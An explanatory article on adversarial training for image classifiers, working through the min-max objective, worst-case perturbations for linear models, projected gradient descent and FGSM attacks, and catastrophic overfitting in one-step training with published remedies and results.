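# Adversarial training as a min-max problem: attacking a classifier's score and training it to hold

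## Scores, losses and the min-max objective

Adversarial training is a method for keeping a machine-learning classifier's decisions correct when someone tampers with its inputs. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs by the animal in them. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which can be very accurate on ordinary inputs yet fail when someone alters an input with a carefully chosen change too small for a person to notice. During adversarial training, an attack algorithm searches for the change that most harms the current model's performance, and the training algorithm then adjusts the model to do better on the changed input. These two steps alternate. Mathematically, this is a minimisation with a maximisation inside it, hence "min-max". Most of the research concerns images, but the formulation does not depend on this.

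### From scores to a decision

A classifier computes one number for each class, called the class score (or "logit" in neural networks), and chooses the class with the highest score. We write f_k(x) for the score of class k on input x, which for a picture is a list of pixel values. Training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, which determine how the scores depend on x.

"Score function" will mean any real-valued function of the input that the model computes and on which its decision depends. A class score is one, and so is the single output of a detector that raises an alarm above some threshold. (Statisticians also use the term for the gradient of a log-density, which is not the sense here.)

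Suppose a classifier assigns images to three classes, cat, fox and dog, and x is a photograph of a cat. The numbers below are invented. The first row holds the scores for the original photograph, and the other two hold the scores after small changes to its pixels, d₁ and d₂.

| Input | cat | fox | dog | margin | cross-entropy | decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2.0 | 1.2 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.43 | cat |
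| x + d₁ | 1.9 | 1.3 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.50 | cat |
| x + d₂ | 1.5 | 1.7 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.86 | fox |

The margin is the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class. A negative margin means a wrong decision. For the untouched photograph, the margin is 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8. With only two classes, a single score f(x) is enough. If we label the classes y = +1 and y = −1 and classify by the sign of f(x), the margin is y f(x).

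An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within stated limits, so that the model's decision becomes wrong. Here x + d₂ is an adversarial example and x + d₁ is not. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates the idea with a picture of a panda that the network labels correctly and a near-copy that looks identical to the human eye but that the network labels incorrectly. The limits are usually meant to keep the change invisible, but the definition only requires that there be limits. The set of changes d within those limits is the perturbation set, S.

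That leaves the last but one column. The obvious thing to minimise in training is the error rate, but it is useless as a guide to small adjustments. Nudge the parameters a little and almost every decision stays what it was, so the error rate does not move and its gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Practitioners therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function of the scores that is large when the decision is badly wrong and small when it is safely right. The common choice is cross-entropy. It turns the scores into probabilities, by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, and then takes minus the logarithm of the true class's probability. For the untouched photograph the cat's probability is about 0.65 and the loss 0.43. An equivalent form shows the link to the margin:

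L(f(x), y) = ln(1 + sum over rival classes k of exp(f_k(x) − f_y(x)))

The loss depends only on the gaps between the true class's score and those of its rivals, and the closest rival contributes the largest term. When the input moves from x to x + d₁, the error count stays at zero but the loss rises from 0.43 to 0.50. This increase provides the information a gradient method needs.

### The objective, from the inside out

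Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the data, pairs (x, y) of an input and its true label:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of L(f(x), y)

The formula has no term for what happens near x. A model can do superbly by this measure and still have an adversarial example next to every photograph in the collection. Adversarial training replaces the loss at x by the worst loss in its permitted neighbourhood:

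min over θ of the average over (x, y) of the max over d in S of L(f(x + d), y)

The inner maximisation holds the parameters fixed and, for one input and its label, looks for the change in S that makes the loss largest. This is the task of someone attacking the model. The robust loss is the average of these largest losses over all inputs, each with its own worst change. The outer minimisation looks for parameters that make the robust loss small. The label y stays fixed throughout, so using the formula means assuming that no change in S alters an input's true class, for example by turning a cat into a fox.

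The order of the two operations matters a good deal. The max sits inside the min, so the attacker moves second, with the parameters in full view. Suppose there are only two parameter settings to choose from and an attacker who can leave the picture alone, darken it or speckle it, with these (again invented) losses:

| | no change | darken | speckle | worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| setting A | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
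| setting B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training selects A, which has the lower loss on the untouched picture. Min-max training selects B, which guarantees a loss of at most 0.7. If the attacker had to commit first, the trainer would choose B against darkening, for a loss of 0.6, and A against speckling, for a loss of 0.2, so the attacker could force a loss of at most 0.6. Moving second is never a disadvantage, and in this example it increases the loss the attacker can force by 0.1.

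Giving the attacker this advantage is a cautious assumption, and for a deployed model it is also fairly realistic. The parameters are fixed, an attacker may have as long as they like to study them, and the owner cannot retrain between receiving an input and classifying it. The attacker's advantage also explains why collecting a batch of adversarial examples once and adding them to the training data does not solve the problem. Those examples were the strongest attacks on the old model, but the retrained model has its own worst cases, which require a new search.

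### Where the formulation came from

The worst-case rule is much older than neural networks. In a 1939 paper, the statistician Abraham Wald treated estimation and hypothesis testing as special cases of one decision problem. He defined loss functions, risk functions and minimax decision rules in the same paper, according to *Abraham Wald*, a biography in MacTutor, an online archive of the history of mathematics. A minimax rule minimises the largest risk over everything that might turn out to be true. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, discussed these rules alongside "Bayes" rules, which minimise an average risk instead. MacTutor notes a dispute over how much Wald owed to John von Neumann's 1928 paper.

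Robust optimisation applied the idea to planning and engineering problems with uncertain data. The planner specifies an uncertainty set, the range in which the true data may lie, and picks the solution that does best under the worst data in that range. The inner maximisation sometimes has a simple formula. In least-squares fitting, guarding against any error of total size up to γ in the data matrix is equivalent to adding a penalty of γ times the length of the coefficient vector to the fitting error. For neural networks, the inner maximisation generally has no such formula.

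Attacks on classifiers also predate the phrase "adversarial example". *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) traces them to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek, got past linear spam filters by altering the text of emails. Work in that line might let an attacker rewrite the whole email, but people were startled by how little an input had to change to fool a neural network.

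Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that discovery in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and coined the term "adversarial example". They posed the attack as the reverse of the inner maximisation, choosing a wrong label and then looking for the smallest change to the image that would make the network output it, with all pixel values still in the valid range. They could solve this only approximately, with a general-purpose optimiser, but for every network they studied and every image they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original. They also fed such examples back into training. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a small network trained this way had a test error below 1.2%, against 1.6% for a network of the same size trained with only weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). These figures measure ordinary accuracy,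 not whether the retrained network resists a fresh attack.

The computation required was an obstacle to adversarial training, because each adversarial example needed its own optimisation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced this to a single gradient computation with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. They trained on an equal mix of the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM examples, continually generating new examples against the current model. On MNIST, this reduced the error rate under FGSM attack from 89.4% to 17.9%.

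In a control experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on randomly perturbed digits, with perturbations of the same maximum size. These networks still had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% under the attack, depending on the kind of noise. Random noise mostly cancels out because its expected effect on a weighted sum of pixels is zero. The benefit of adversarial training therefore came almost entirely from searching for harmful changes. Goodfellow and colleagues already noted that the procedure can be seen as minimising the worst-case error against an adversary, but they actually minimised the half-and-half mixture.

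Two papers from November 2015 made the worst-case loss the training objective. In *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) criticised earlier methods as heuristics with no analysis to show that the resulting classifiers were robust. They stated the min-max problem for a general loss and noted that the objective is the error rate under attack when the loss is one for a mistake and zero otherwise, though in practice a smooth surrogate replaces this loss. In *Understanding Adversarial Training*, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) derived the same formula from robust optimisation, with one uncertainty set around each training input. Both groups approximated the inner maximisation. Shaham and colleagues considered an exact solution intractable in general, so they took one step on each input to increase the loss, then one step on the parameters to decrease it, and expected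 this to double the training time. Huang and colleagues replaced the network with a linear approximation around the input.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, kept the formula but used projected gradient descent (PGD) for the inner step. PGD takes many small gradient steps while staying inside S, and it became the standard method. Much of the earlier work had built defences against particular attacks, but they wanted to use the formula to state first which changes a model must withstand, and then train towards that as a guarantee.

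### What a small robust loss would guarantee

If the loss is cross-entropy and the largest loss anywhere in S for some input is below ln 2, about 0.69, then the true class keeps a probability above one half under every permitted change. No other class can overtake it, so there is no adversarial example for that input. This guarantee covers every attack algorithm restricted to permitted changes, including those not yet invented.

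The average gives a weaker but still useful guarantee. Because cross-entropy is never negative, the share of inputs whose worst loss reaches 0.69 cannot exceed the robust loss divided by 0.69. A robust loss of 0.07 would mean that at most about one input in ten has an adversarial example. This guarantee covers only the changes in S and the data used to compute the average, so a small robust loss on the training set does not guarantee a small one on new inputs.

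The robust loss of a neural network is usually impossible to compute, because the loss has many separate peaks as a function of d and an attack climbs only one of them. The loss that the attack reaches is a lower bound on the true maximum. A successful attack therefore proves that an input is vulnerable, but a failed attack shows only that this particular search found nothing. An attacker who tried only d₁ on the cat photograph would have missed d₂, which is in the same set, and wrongly reported that the classifier was robust.

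Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to MNIST digits, with a standard deviation of 1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, until the digits were hardly readable. The classifier still got 51% of them right. When they instead used optimised changes of about 0.06 on the same scale, one sixteenth of the size, it got none right. Testing these networks with random noise alone would have made them seem far more robust than they were.

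Weak gradient-based attacks can mislead in the same way. Mądry and colleagues object that Shaham and colleagues tested only against FGSM and reported 70% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.7 on that scale. Such an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey by changing each pixel by at most 0.5, and no classifier can tell identical grey images apart. If Mądry and colleagues give the figure correctly, adversarial examples must have existed for most of the images in that test, and FGSM missed them.

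This also applies to their own attack. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were close together, with no outliers. That is decent evidence that other gradient-based searches would do little better, though they concede that it doesn't rule out isolated, much higher peaks that such searches rarely reach. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and how close the two are depends on the attack.

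A weak inner search does more damage in training than in testing, because the outer step updates the parameters using whatever examples the search returns. Training can then move the parameters to values where the search fails to find adversarial examples that still exist. For example, when Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large permitted change, the networks learned to handle those examples but had no robustness to PGD.

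## A linear classifier solved by hand

For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the worst permitted change to the input exactly, so the inner search cannot miss a worse one. With that formula, one can work through the whole min-max problem on paper and see which input features the trained classifier uses.

### The worst change

A linear classifier with two classes has a single score, f(x) = w·x + b. Here w·x is the weighted sum of the input's features, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and so on, and b is a constant. If an attacker adds d to the input, the margin becomes

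y f(x + d) = y f(x) + y w·d

The attacker can only influence the second term, and x does not appear in it. Suppose the attacker may change each feature by at most ε. The features then don't compete for a shared budget, so the worst change moves every one of them by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the margin: d_i = −ε y sign(w_i). Each feature takes ε|w_i| off the margin, and the attacked margin (the smallest margin within the perturbation set) is

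y f(x) − ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

If the limit applies to the Euclidean length of d instead, a larger change to one feature leaves less room to change the others. The worst d points directly opposite to y w, and the attack subtracts ε times the Euclidean length of w.

Both results are cases of one rule. If any chosen norm of d is limited to ε, the attacked margin is y f(x) − ε‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of w. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines the dual norm as the largest value of w·d over all d with norm at most 1. The dual of the largest-coordinate norm is the L1 norm, the sum of the coordinates' absolute values, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual.

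None of this depends on the choice of loss. Any loss that falls as the margin grows is largest where the margin is smallest, so the same d maximises all such losses. For the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy with two classes, a limit on each feature turns the inner maximum into

ln(1 + exp(−y f(x) + ε‖w‖₁))

Feng and Paudice (2026) study this objective in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (2021) solves the inner problem for the exponential loss in the same way. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), is slightly different because it is flat for margins above 1. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues point out in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that if an input's loss is still zero after the worst change, every permitted change does equally well. A theorem in *Efficient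 Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) extends the result to any convex loss, including regression losses that penalise errors in both directions. The worst change then shifts the score up or down by ε‖w‖\*, whichever gives the larger loss.

The formula also explains why FGSM works so well on linear models. The gradient of the loss with respect to x is a positive multiple of −y w, so a single step along its sign gives the worst change under a per-feature limit. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a logistic regression that classified handwritten 3s and 7s with a 1.6% error rate. When they allowed each pixel to change by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rate rose to 99%.

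A linear classifier also allows an exact test of robustness. An input is safe if and only if its clean margin exceeds ε‖w‖\*, so the clean margin divided by ‖w‖\* is the smallest radius at which an attack reaches the decision boundary.

### One strong feature and twenty weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses a classification problem with one reliable feature and many weak ones. In a small version, without noise for now, the strong feature equals 1.0y, each of twenty weak features equals 0.1y, and b is zero. The attacker may change every feature by up to 0.2. That is enough to push a weak feature from 0.1y to −0.1y, where it points to the wrong class, but the strong feature can only be pushed down to 0.8y.

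| Weights | clean margin | sum of absolute weights | attacked margin | radius that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all equal to 1 | 3.0 | 21 | 3.0 − 4.2 = −1.2 | 0.14 |
| strong 1, weak 0.1 | 1.2 | 3 | 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6 | 0.40 |
| strong 1, weak 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 1.00 |

The equal-weight classifier has the largest clean margin and is the only one that fails. (The last column is the fairer comparison between rows, because doubling all the weights doubles both margins without changing a single decision.)

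The outer step starts with every weight equal to 1. While the weights are positive, the attacked margin is 0.8 times the strong weight minus 0.1 times the sum of the weak ones. Its derivative is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the strong weight and 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 for each weak weight. Raising the attacked margin lowers the loss, so gradient descent increases the strong weight and shrinks the weak ones. After updates whose step sizes add up to t (counting the slope of the loss as part of the step size), the strong weight is 1 + 0.8t and each weak weight is 1 − 0.1t. The attacked margin passes zero at t ≈ 1.4, when the weak weights are still 0.86. The classifier is then robust, but a larger attacked margin still lowers the logistic loss, so the weak weights keep shrinking until they reach zero at t = 10. Training doesn't push them below zero, because a negative weak weight would lower the clean margin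 and also let the attacker reduce it further.

This calculation substitutes the formula for the worst change into the loss before differentiating. Balcan and colleagues prove that training that instead alternates between a fixed attack and a full refit need not converge, even on linear models.

Equal weights were convenient to start with, but ordinary training would not produce them. The derivative of the clean margin is 1.0 for the strong feature's weight and 0.1 for each weak feature's weight, so ordinary gradient descent from zero gives the strong feature ten times the weight of a weak one. These weights, shown in the second row of the table, still classify correctly under attack. But with 200 weak features instead of twenty, the same ten-to-one ratio gives a clean margin of 3, a sum of absolute weights of 21, and an attacked margin of −1.2. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation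 of adversarial examples on this effect. As the number of features grows, the limit on each feature stays the same, but the total possible change in the score grows proportionally. An image has thousands of pixels, so individually invisible changes can add up to a large change in the score.

Feng and Paudice prove a general version of the contrast for data that a linear classifier can separate even under attack. With any constant step size, adversarial gradient descent converges in direction to the weights with the largest attacked margin for their Euclidean length, whereas ordinary training tends towards those with the largest clean margin. In the example, the first are the weights that use only the strong feature, and the second are the ten-to-one weights. The error shrinks very slowly, like ln ln t / ln t after t steps.

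The same pattern appears in real data. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s, with an attack radius of 0.2 per pixel, and compared each pixel's weight with its correlation with the label. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to barely correlated pixels. The adversarially trained one gave none to pixels below a certain correlation, as expected, since the derivative of the attacked margin is roughly a feature's correlation minus ε. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on only the most correlated pixels was more robust than the adversarially trained one. On a linear problem, much of the benefit of adversarial training may therefore come from choosing the right features.

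### The same features under a Euclidean limit

Suppose the attacker may instead choose any d of Euclidean length up to 0.2. The vector of equal weights has length √21 ≈ 4.58, so the strongest attack reduces the margin by 0.92, to about 2.08. This attack changes each of the 21 features by only 0.044, which is too little to reverse a weak feature's sign.

The outer step changes too. At equal weights, the derivative of the attacked margin is about 0.96 for the strong weight and 0.056 for each weak one, so training increases both. If a weak weight were zero, its derivative would be the full 0.1, because a tiny weight adds almost nothing to the length of w, so training never drops the weak features. The weights move towards the ten-to-one ratio, as in ordinary training. The attacker then needs a change of length 1.10 to reach the boundary, compared with 1.00 if the classifier used only the strong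 feature.

A Euclidean limit of 0.2 is much smaller than a limit of 0.2 on each feature, since moving all 21 features by 0.2 makes a change of length 0.92. If the Euclidean attacker has a radius of 0.92 instead, equal weights fail with the same margin of −1.2 as before, and training at first shrinks the weak weights. But it stops at a tenth of the strong weight, because 1.10 is still better than 1.00. The shape of the perturbation set therefore decides whether the final classifier uses the weak features, and choosing a norm for convenience makes that decision without considering the data.

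### A penalty inside the loss

The term ε‖w‖₁ looks like a familiar form of regularisation, in which the trainer adds a penalty on large weights to discourage overfitting:

- adversarial training: ln(1 + exp(−y f(x) + ε‖w‖₁))
- L1 regularisation: ln(1 + exp(−y f(x))) + λ‖w‖₁

The difference is whether the penalty is inside or outside the loss. When it is inside, its effect on the weights is multiplied by the slope of the loss at the attacked margin. For the logistic loss, that slope is 0.31 at an attacked margin of 0.8 and about 0.0007 at 7.2, so the penalty has little effect on inputs that the classifier already classifies correctly by a wide margin. When the penalty is outside the loss, its effect on the weights doesn't depend on the margins.

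In the example, an L1 penalty with λ = 0.2 also removes the weak features, but it stops the strong weight at 1.39, where the benefit of a larger margin balances the penalty. With λ = 0.5 or more, it removes the strong feature too. With an attack radius of 0.5, the strong weight keeps growing because its derivative is still 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Goodfellow and colleagues saw this on MNIST, where adversarial training with a radius of 0.25 gave good results. When they instead put an L1 penalty on the first layer of a similar network, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too large, and training error stayed above 5%. Smaller coefficients let training succeed but brought no benefit. They also note that the penalty inside the loss is not always the weaker one. If the model cannot fit the data well, the margins stay small, the penalty never fades, and adversarial training makes the underfitting worse. With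 the hinge loss, the two objectives coincide when λ = ε and every clean margin is at most 1, because the attacked margins are then at most 1 too, and the loss is linear over that range.

For linear models, *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) describes adversarial training as translating the data with respect to the loss, and weight decay as scaling the loss. An attack moves each class a fixed distance towards the decision boundary, whereas shrinking all the weights by a common factor only reduces every margin in the same proportion.

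### What the weak features were worth

So far, dropping the weak features has not reduced accuracy on clean inputs, since the strong feature alone classifies them all correctly. But if we add independent, normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 to each feature, the strong feature sometimes has the wrong sign, and the weak features provide separate evidence that can correct it.

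For normally distributed classes, the most accurate classifier on clean inputs has weights equal to the inverse covariance matrix times the mean, as restated in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021). When the noise is independent and equal across features, these weights are proportional to the means, which gives the ten-to-one weights again. They classify 98.6% of clean inputs correctly, compared with 97.7% for the strong feature alone. Under the per-feature attack of 0.2, they classify 86.3% correctly, compared with 94.5% for the strong feature alone. The weights on the twenty weak features cause both the higher accuracy on clean inputs and the lower accuracy under attack.

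*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) derives the best robust classifiers for such data. Under a per-feature limit, the best linear classifier subtracts ε from the size of each mean and sets any negative result to zero. In the example, this leaves 0.8 for the strong feature and zero for the weak ones. Under a Euclidean limit with equally common classes, the classifier that is most accurate on clean data is also the most robust, so there is no trade-off. When one class is more common, the trade-off returns because the best boundary moves.

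Tsipras and colleagues proved that the conflict can be much more severe, whatever classifier is used. In their problem, the strong feature has the right sign 95% of the time, and there are enough noisy weak features to give over 99% accuracy together. As in the example, the attacker may shift each feature by twice a weak feature's mean. If the attacker takes an input from class +1 whose strong feature is correct and shifts its weak features to look like those of class −1, the result is indistinguishable from an untouched input of class −1 whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy must classify at least four in five of those untouched inputs correctly, so it misclassifies at least four in five of the shifted ones. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%. Relying on the strong feature alone gives 95% clean and robust accuracy, and in their analysis adversarial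 training finds that solution. Image networks also lose clean accuracy under adversarial training, but nobody can derive the cause from a formula as in this problem.

### Why the formula fails for deep networks

A linear classifier with more than two classes still has a closed form for the attacked margin. The two-class formula, applied to the difference of weight vectors, gives a margin between the true class and each other class, and the attacked margin is the smallest of these. The derivation fails when the score's gradient changes with the input.

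The linear formula can miss the worst change when a network contains ReLUs, units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, suppose a network has one input feature, which an attacker can change by any d between −0.2 and 0.2, and its margin is 0.3 + d − 8 max(0, d − 0.1). The gradient at d = 0 is 1, so the linear formula puts the worst change at d = −0.2, where the margin is still positive at 0.1. But the ReLU switches on above d = 0.1, and the margin falls to −0.3 at d = 0.2. Checking both sides of the switch is easy with one ReLU, but a deep network has a huge number of on-off combinations, each with its own linear formula, and the allowed perturbations may span many of them.

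For a very small radius, the linear formula remains a good approximation if the gradient of the score replaces w. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, studied a method closely related to adversarial training for networks with one hidden layer. As the radius shrinks and the data and the network grow, training selects, among the most accurate classifiers, one with a low weighted sum of the average dual norm of the gradient and a measure of the network's complexity. Under a per-feature limit, this favours gradients that are zero for most pixels, much as the linear example favoured zero weights.

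For larger radii, one can compute an upper bound on the loss instead of the exact maximum. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) constructs a convex set containing everything the network's units could output under a permitted change to the input, and then minimises the worst loss over that set. The set may also contain outputs that no real input produces, so the bound can be too high and the method may flag harmless inputs. An attack, by contrast, can only underestimate the worst loss.

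## The inner maximisation: how the search finds a damaging change

Since no formula gives the worst change for a deep network, adversarial training has to search for a damaging one. Most searches follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each pixel, this gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as the pixel gets brighter. Training software computes it by backpropagation, which also computes the gradient for the parameters.

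### Projected gradient descent, step by step

PGD holds the parameters fixed and works on one image and its label:

1. Pick a random starting change d inside the perturbation set S.
2. Run the network on x + d and backpropagate to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative.
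4. If a pixel has left its permitted range, put it back at the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2, K times in all, and use the final x + d.

In symbols, one round is

d ← Π_S( d + α sign(∇_d L(f(x + d), y)) )

where Π_S is the projection onto S. (The method is a "descent" on minus the loss, so it climbs the loss itself.) The loss here is usually cross-entropy, but the same steps can climb any differentiable score.

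With a radius of 8, a pixel whose original value is 100 can range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and the loss rises with brightness, a first step of 2 takes it to 107. The second step takes it to 109, outside the range, so the projection cuts it back to 108. It stays there as long as the gradient keeps its sign. The sign can flip because thousands of other pixels have also moved, and then the next step takes the pixel to 106. Each step moves every pixel by the same 2 units before projection, however strongly the pixel affects the loss.

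Mądry and colleagues step along the sign of the gradient because this makes the step size easier to choose. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they trained with these settings and seven steps. Seven steps of 2 can move a pixel 14 units, most of its 16-unit range, so a poor starting point does little harm. On MNIST they used 40 steps of 0.01 with a radius of 0.3. They ran the search only once per image in each pass through the data, since the image would get a new random start in the next pass.

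FGSM is the one-step case. It starts at d = 0 and moves the full radius, so the pixel in the example goes straight from 100 to 108 or 92. If the loss were linear inside S, further steps would not increase it.

The earlier one-feature network with a ReLU, whose margin is 0.3 + d − 8 max(0, d − 0.1) for d between −0.2 and 0.2, shows why a random start helps. Like the linear formula, FGSM ends at d = −0.2 and misses the error at d = 0.2. Taking repeated small steps from zero leads to the same place. But if the search starts anywhere above 0.1, the slope has the opposite sign, so the search moves to d = 0.2 and finds the error. A quarter of the permitted range lies above 0.1, so one random start succeeds with probability 1/4, and at least one of twenty succeeds with probability 99.7%.

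Real networks show a milder version of this. One MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD classified 95.6% of test digits correctly under FGSM and 93.2% under a single 40-step run of PGD. Its accuracy fell to 90.4% with twenty random starts per digit, and to 89.3% when each of those runs took 100 steps.

### The landscape inside the perturbation set

Mądry and colleagues restarted gradient ascent 100,000 times per image and reached many separate local maxima with almost the same loss. Each run levelled off after a few steps. Before 2017, researchers had good reason to think the inner problem hopeless, because gradient steps find only a local maximum, which depends on where they start. The distances between the maxima were close to what one would expect between two random points in the set, and the directions to them from the original image were nearly at right angles. Along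 the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped but stayed well above its value at a random point.

Mądry and colleagues concluded that it hardly matters which local maximum the search reaches. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD, so a network trained to withstand PGD would withstand all such attacks. They compared this to cryptography, where a cipher need only resist attackers with a realistic amount of computing time. They argued that a realistic attacker in machine learning uses gradients, because nearly all optimisation in the field does.

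This is a conjecture from experiments. It doesn't cover the isolated higher peaks that they concede, or attacks that need no gradients, such as those that only query the network's outputs. It also doesn't carry over to a network with misleading gradients, where every gradient search may stop at the same low level, so agreement between runs isn't evidence for the conjecture. Nearly equal losses can also fall on different sides of a decision boundary. On the MNIST network, a single 40-step run failed where one of twenty succeeded for 2.8% of the digits.

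### What a weak search does to training

Training with FGSM at a large radius can produce a network that resists FGSM but not PGD, a failure known as label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute one change per image, so the network can learn to infer the label from the pattern of the change instead of learning to classify the image despite it. Mądry and colleagues found that such networks also do badly on untouched images, which carry no such pattern. They found FGSM reasonable to train with at small radii, because the loss was often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD found similar changes.

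The loss need not stay that way, though. In catastrophic overfitting, one-step training works for many epochs (passes through the training data), and then robustness to multi-step attacks collapses while robustness to the one-step attack remains. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a network with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 and saved its parameters every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under PGD-10 (PGD with ten steps) fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD-10 fell from 0.82 to 0.00, which means the two directions had become perpendicular. From then on the network was in effect training on clean data, which would explain the rise in clean accuracy.

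The immediate cause is that the loss stops being close to linear inside the perturbation set. Suppose that, along the direction of the gradient, the margin is 0.3 at the original image, falls to −0.1 halfway to the edge of the set, and rises to 0.4 at the edge. FGSM takes one full-length step to the edge and returns an input that is easier to classify than the original. PGD with smaller steps stops near the halfway point and finds a misclassified input. If training uses only the input at the edge, the loss there is low and the update isn't aimed at removing the dip in the margin.

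Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, counted the training inputs for which the attack step lowers the loss. At a radius of 16/255, a few of them existed before the collapse. During the collapse, robust accuracy fell from its peak to almost zero within 18 parameter updates, and the number of such inputs per update rose from 0 to 70. Lin explains this as a vicious circle in which updating on these inputs bends the loss further, and a more bent loss produces more of them. The timing alone would not establish this, but Lin also tested changes to the training. Leaving these inputs out delayed the collapse without preventing it, while adding a penalty on them to the loss prevented it. So the inputs seem to speed up the bending of the loss, but they are not its only cause.

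Training does not recover from the collapse because the training loss is almost flat between the robust and collapsed parameters, so its gradient does little to move the parameters back. Pan measured the loss and accuracy along a straight line in parameter space, from a running average of the recent parameters, which was still robust, to the collapsed ones. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% along this line, while accuracy under PGD-10 dropped by about three quarters. The first images to lose their robustness tended to be those with the smallest clean margins.

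The collapse is also easy to miss. In Pan's experiment, robust accuracy measured with a PGD attack of only three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% after the collapse, even though PGD-10 could defeat the network on most images. This is gradient masking, where the network looks robust because a short search that follows its gradients fails to find a damaging change.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) explains the same event differently, by comparing it to a backdoor attack. In such an attack, someone plants a mark in the training images so that the network learns to associate the mark with a label. On this account, the one-step perturbation acts as the mark, and the network overfits to it. This is close to the older idea of label leaking. It need not conflict with the geometric account, since a network that reacts sharply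 to one pattern is likely to have a strongly curved loss around the image. Consistent with this, Lin found that the network's early layers distort first and most, and that removing their largest weights after the collapse restored part of the robustness.

### Keeping one-step training from collapsing

*SORA* (2026) groups the known remedies by what they change, including the noise in the attack, the training loss and the size of the attack step. The simplest is a random start. In Lin's version, each pixel starts at a random point within the radius ε, moves by 1.25ε along the sign of the gradient and is then clipped to the permitted range.

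*FastAT Benchmark* (2026) describes N-FGSM, a variant with more noise, which draws the starting point from a range wider than the radius. Lin's experiments used noise of up to 2ε, then a step of ε, and left out the projection. A pixel can therefore end up as far as 3ε from its original value, so some training inputs lie well outside the set the network has to withstand.

Regularisers act more directly on the curvature of the loss. Gradient alignment adds a penalty when the input gradients at different points near an image point in different directions, which pushes the loss towards being linear there. This takes a lot of computation because training must differentiate the gradients in the penalty again. Lin's penalty instead grows with the number of inputs whose loss fell during the attack step, and with how much the step changed their losses and scores. The network has already computed all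 of these values.

Lin trained networks on CIFAR-10 with each method and attacked the final networks with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs, and training time.

| Training method | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 46.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 |
| N-FGSM | 47.9 | 36.2 | 27.1 | 8.3 | 11.0 |
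| Gradient alignment | 47.8 | 34.9 | 27.9 | 11.5 | 36.1 |
| N-FGSM with Lin's penalty | 48.3 | 36.5 | 28.2 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| PGD-2 | 45.3 | 33.0 | 24.3 | 11.2 | 16.4 |
| PGD-10 (20 steps at 32/255) | 50.7 | 38.6 | 29.3 | 16.1 | 59.1 |

A random start alone is enough at 8/255 but useless from 12/255 upwards. Even at 8/255, success may depend on luck. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, the average was 10.6% with a standard deviation of 13.1, because some runs collapsed and others didn't. Adding more noise only moves the problem to larger radii. At 32/255, N-FGSM's runs varied widely on CIFAR-10 and all ended at zero on CIFAR-100.

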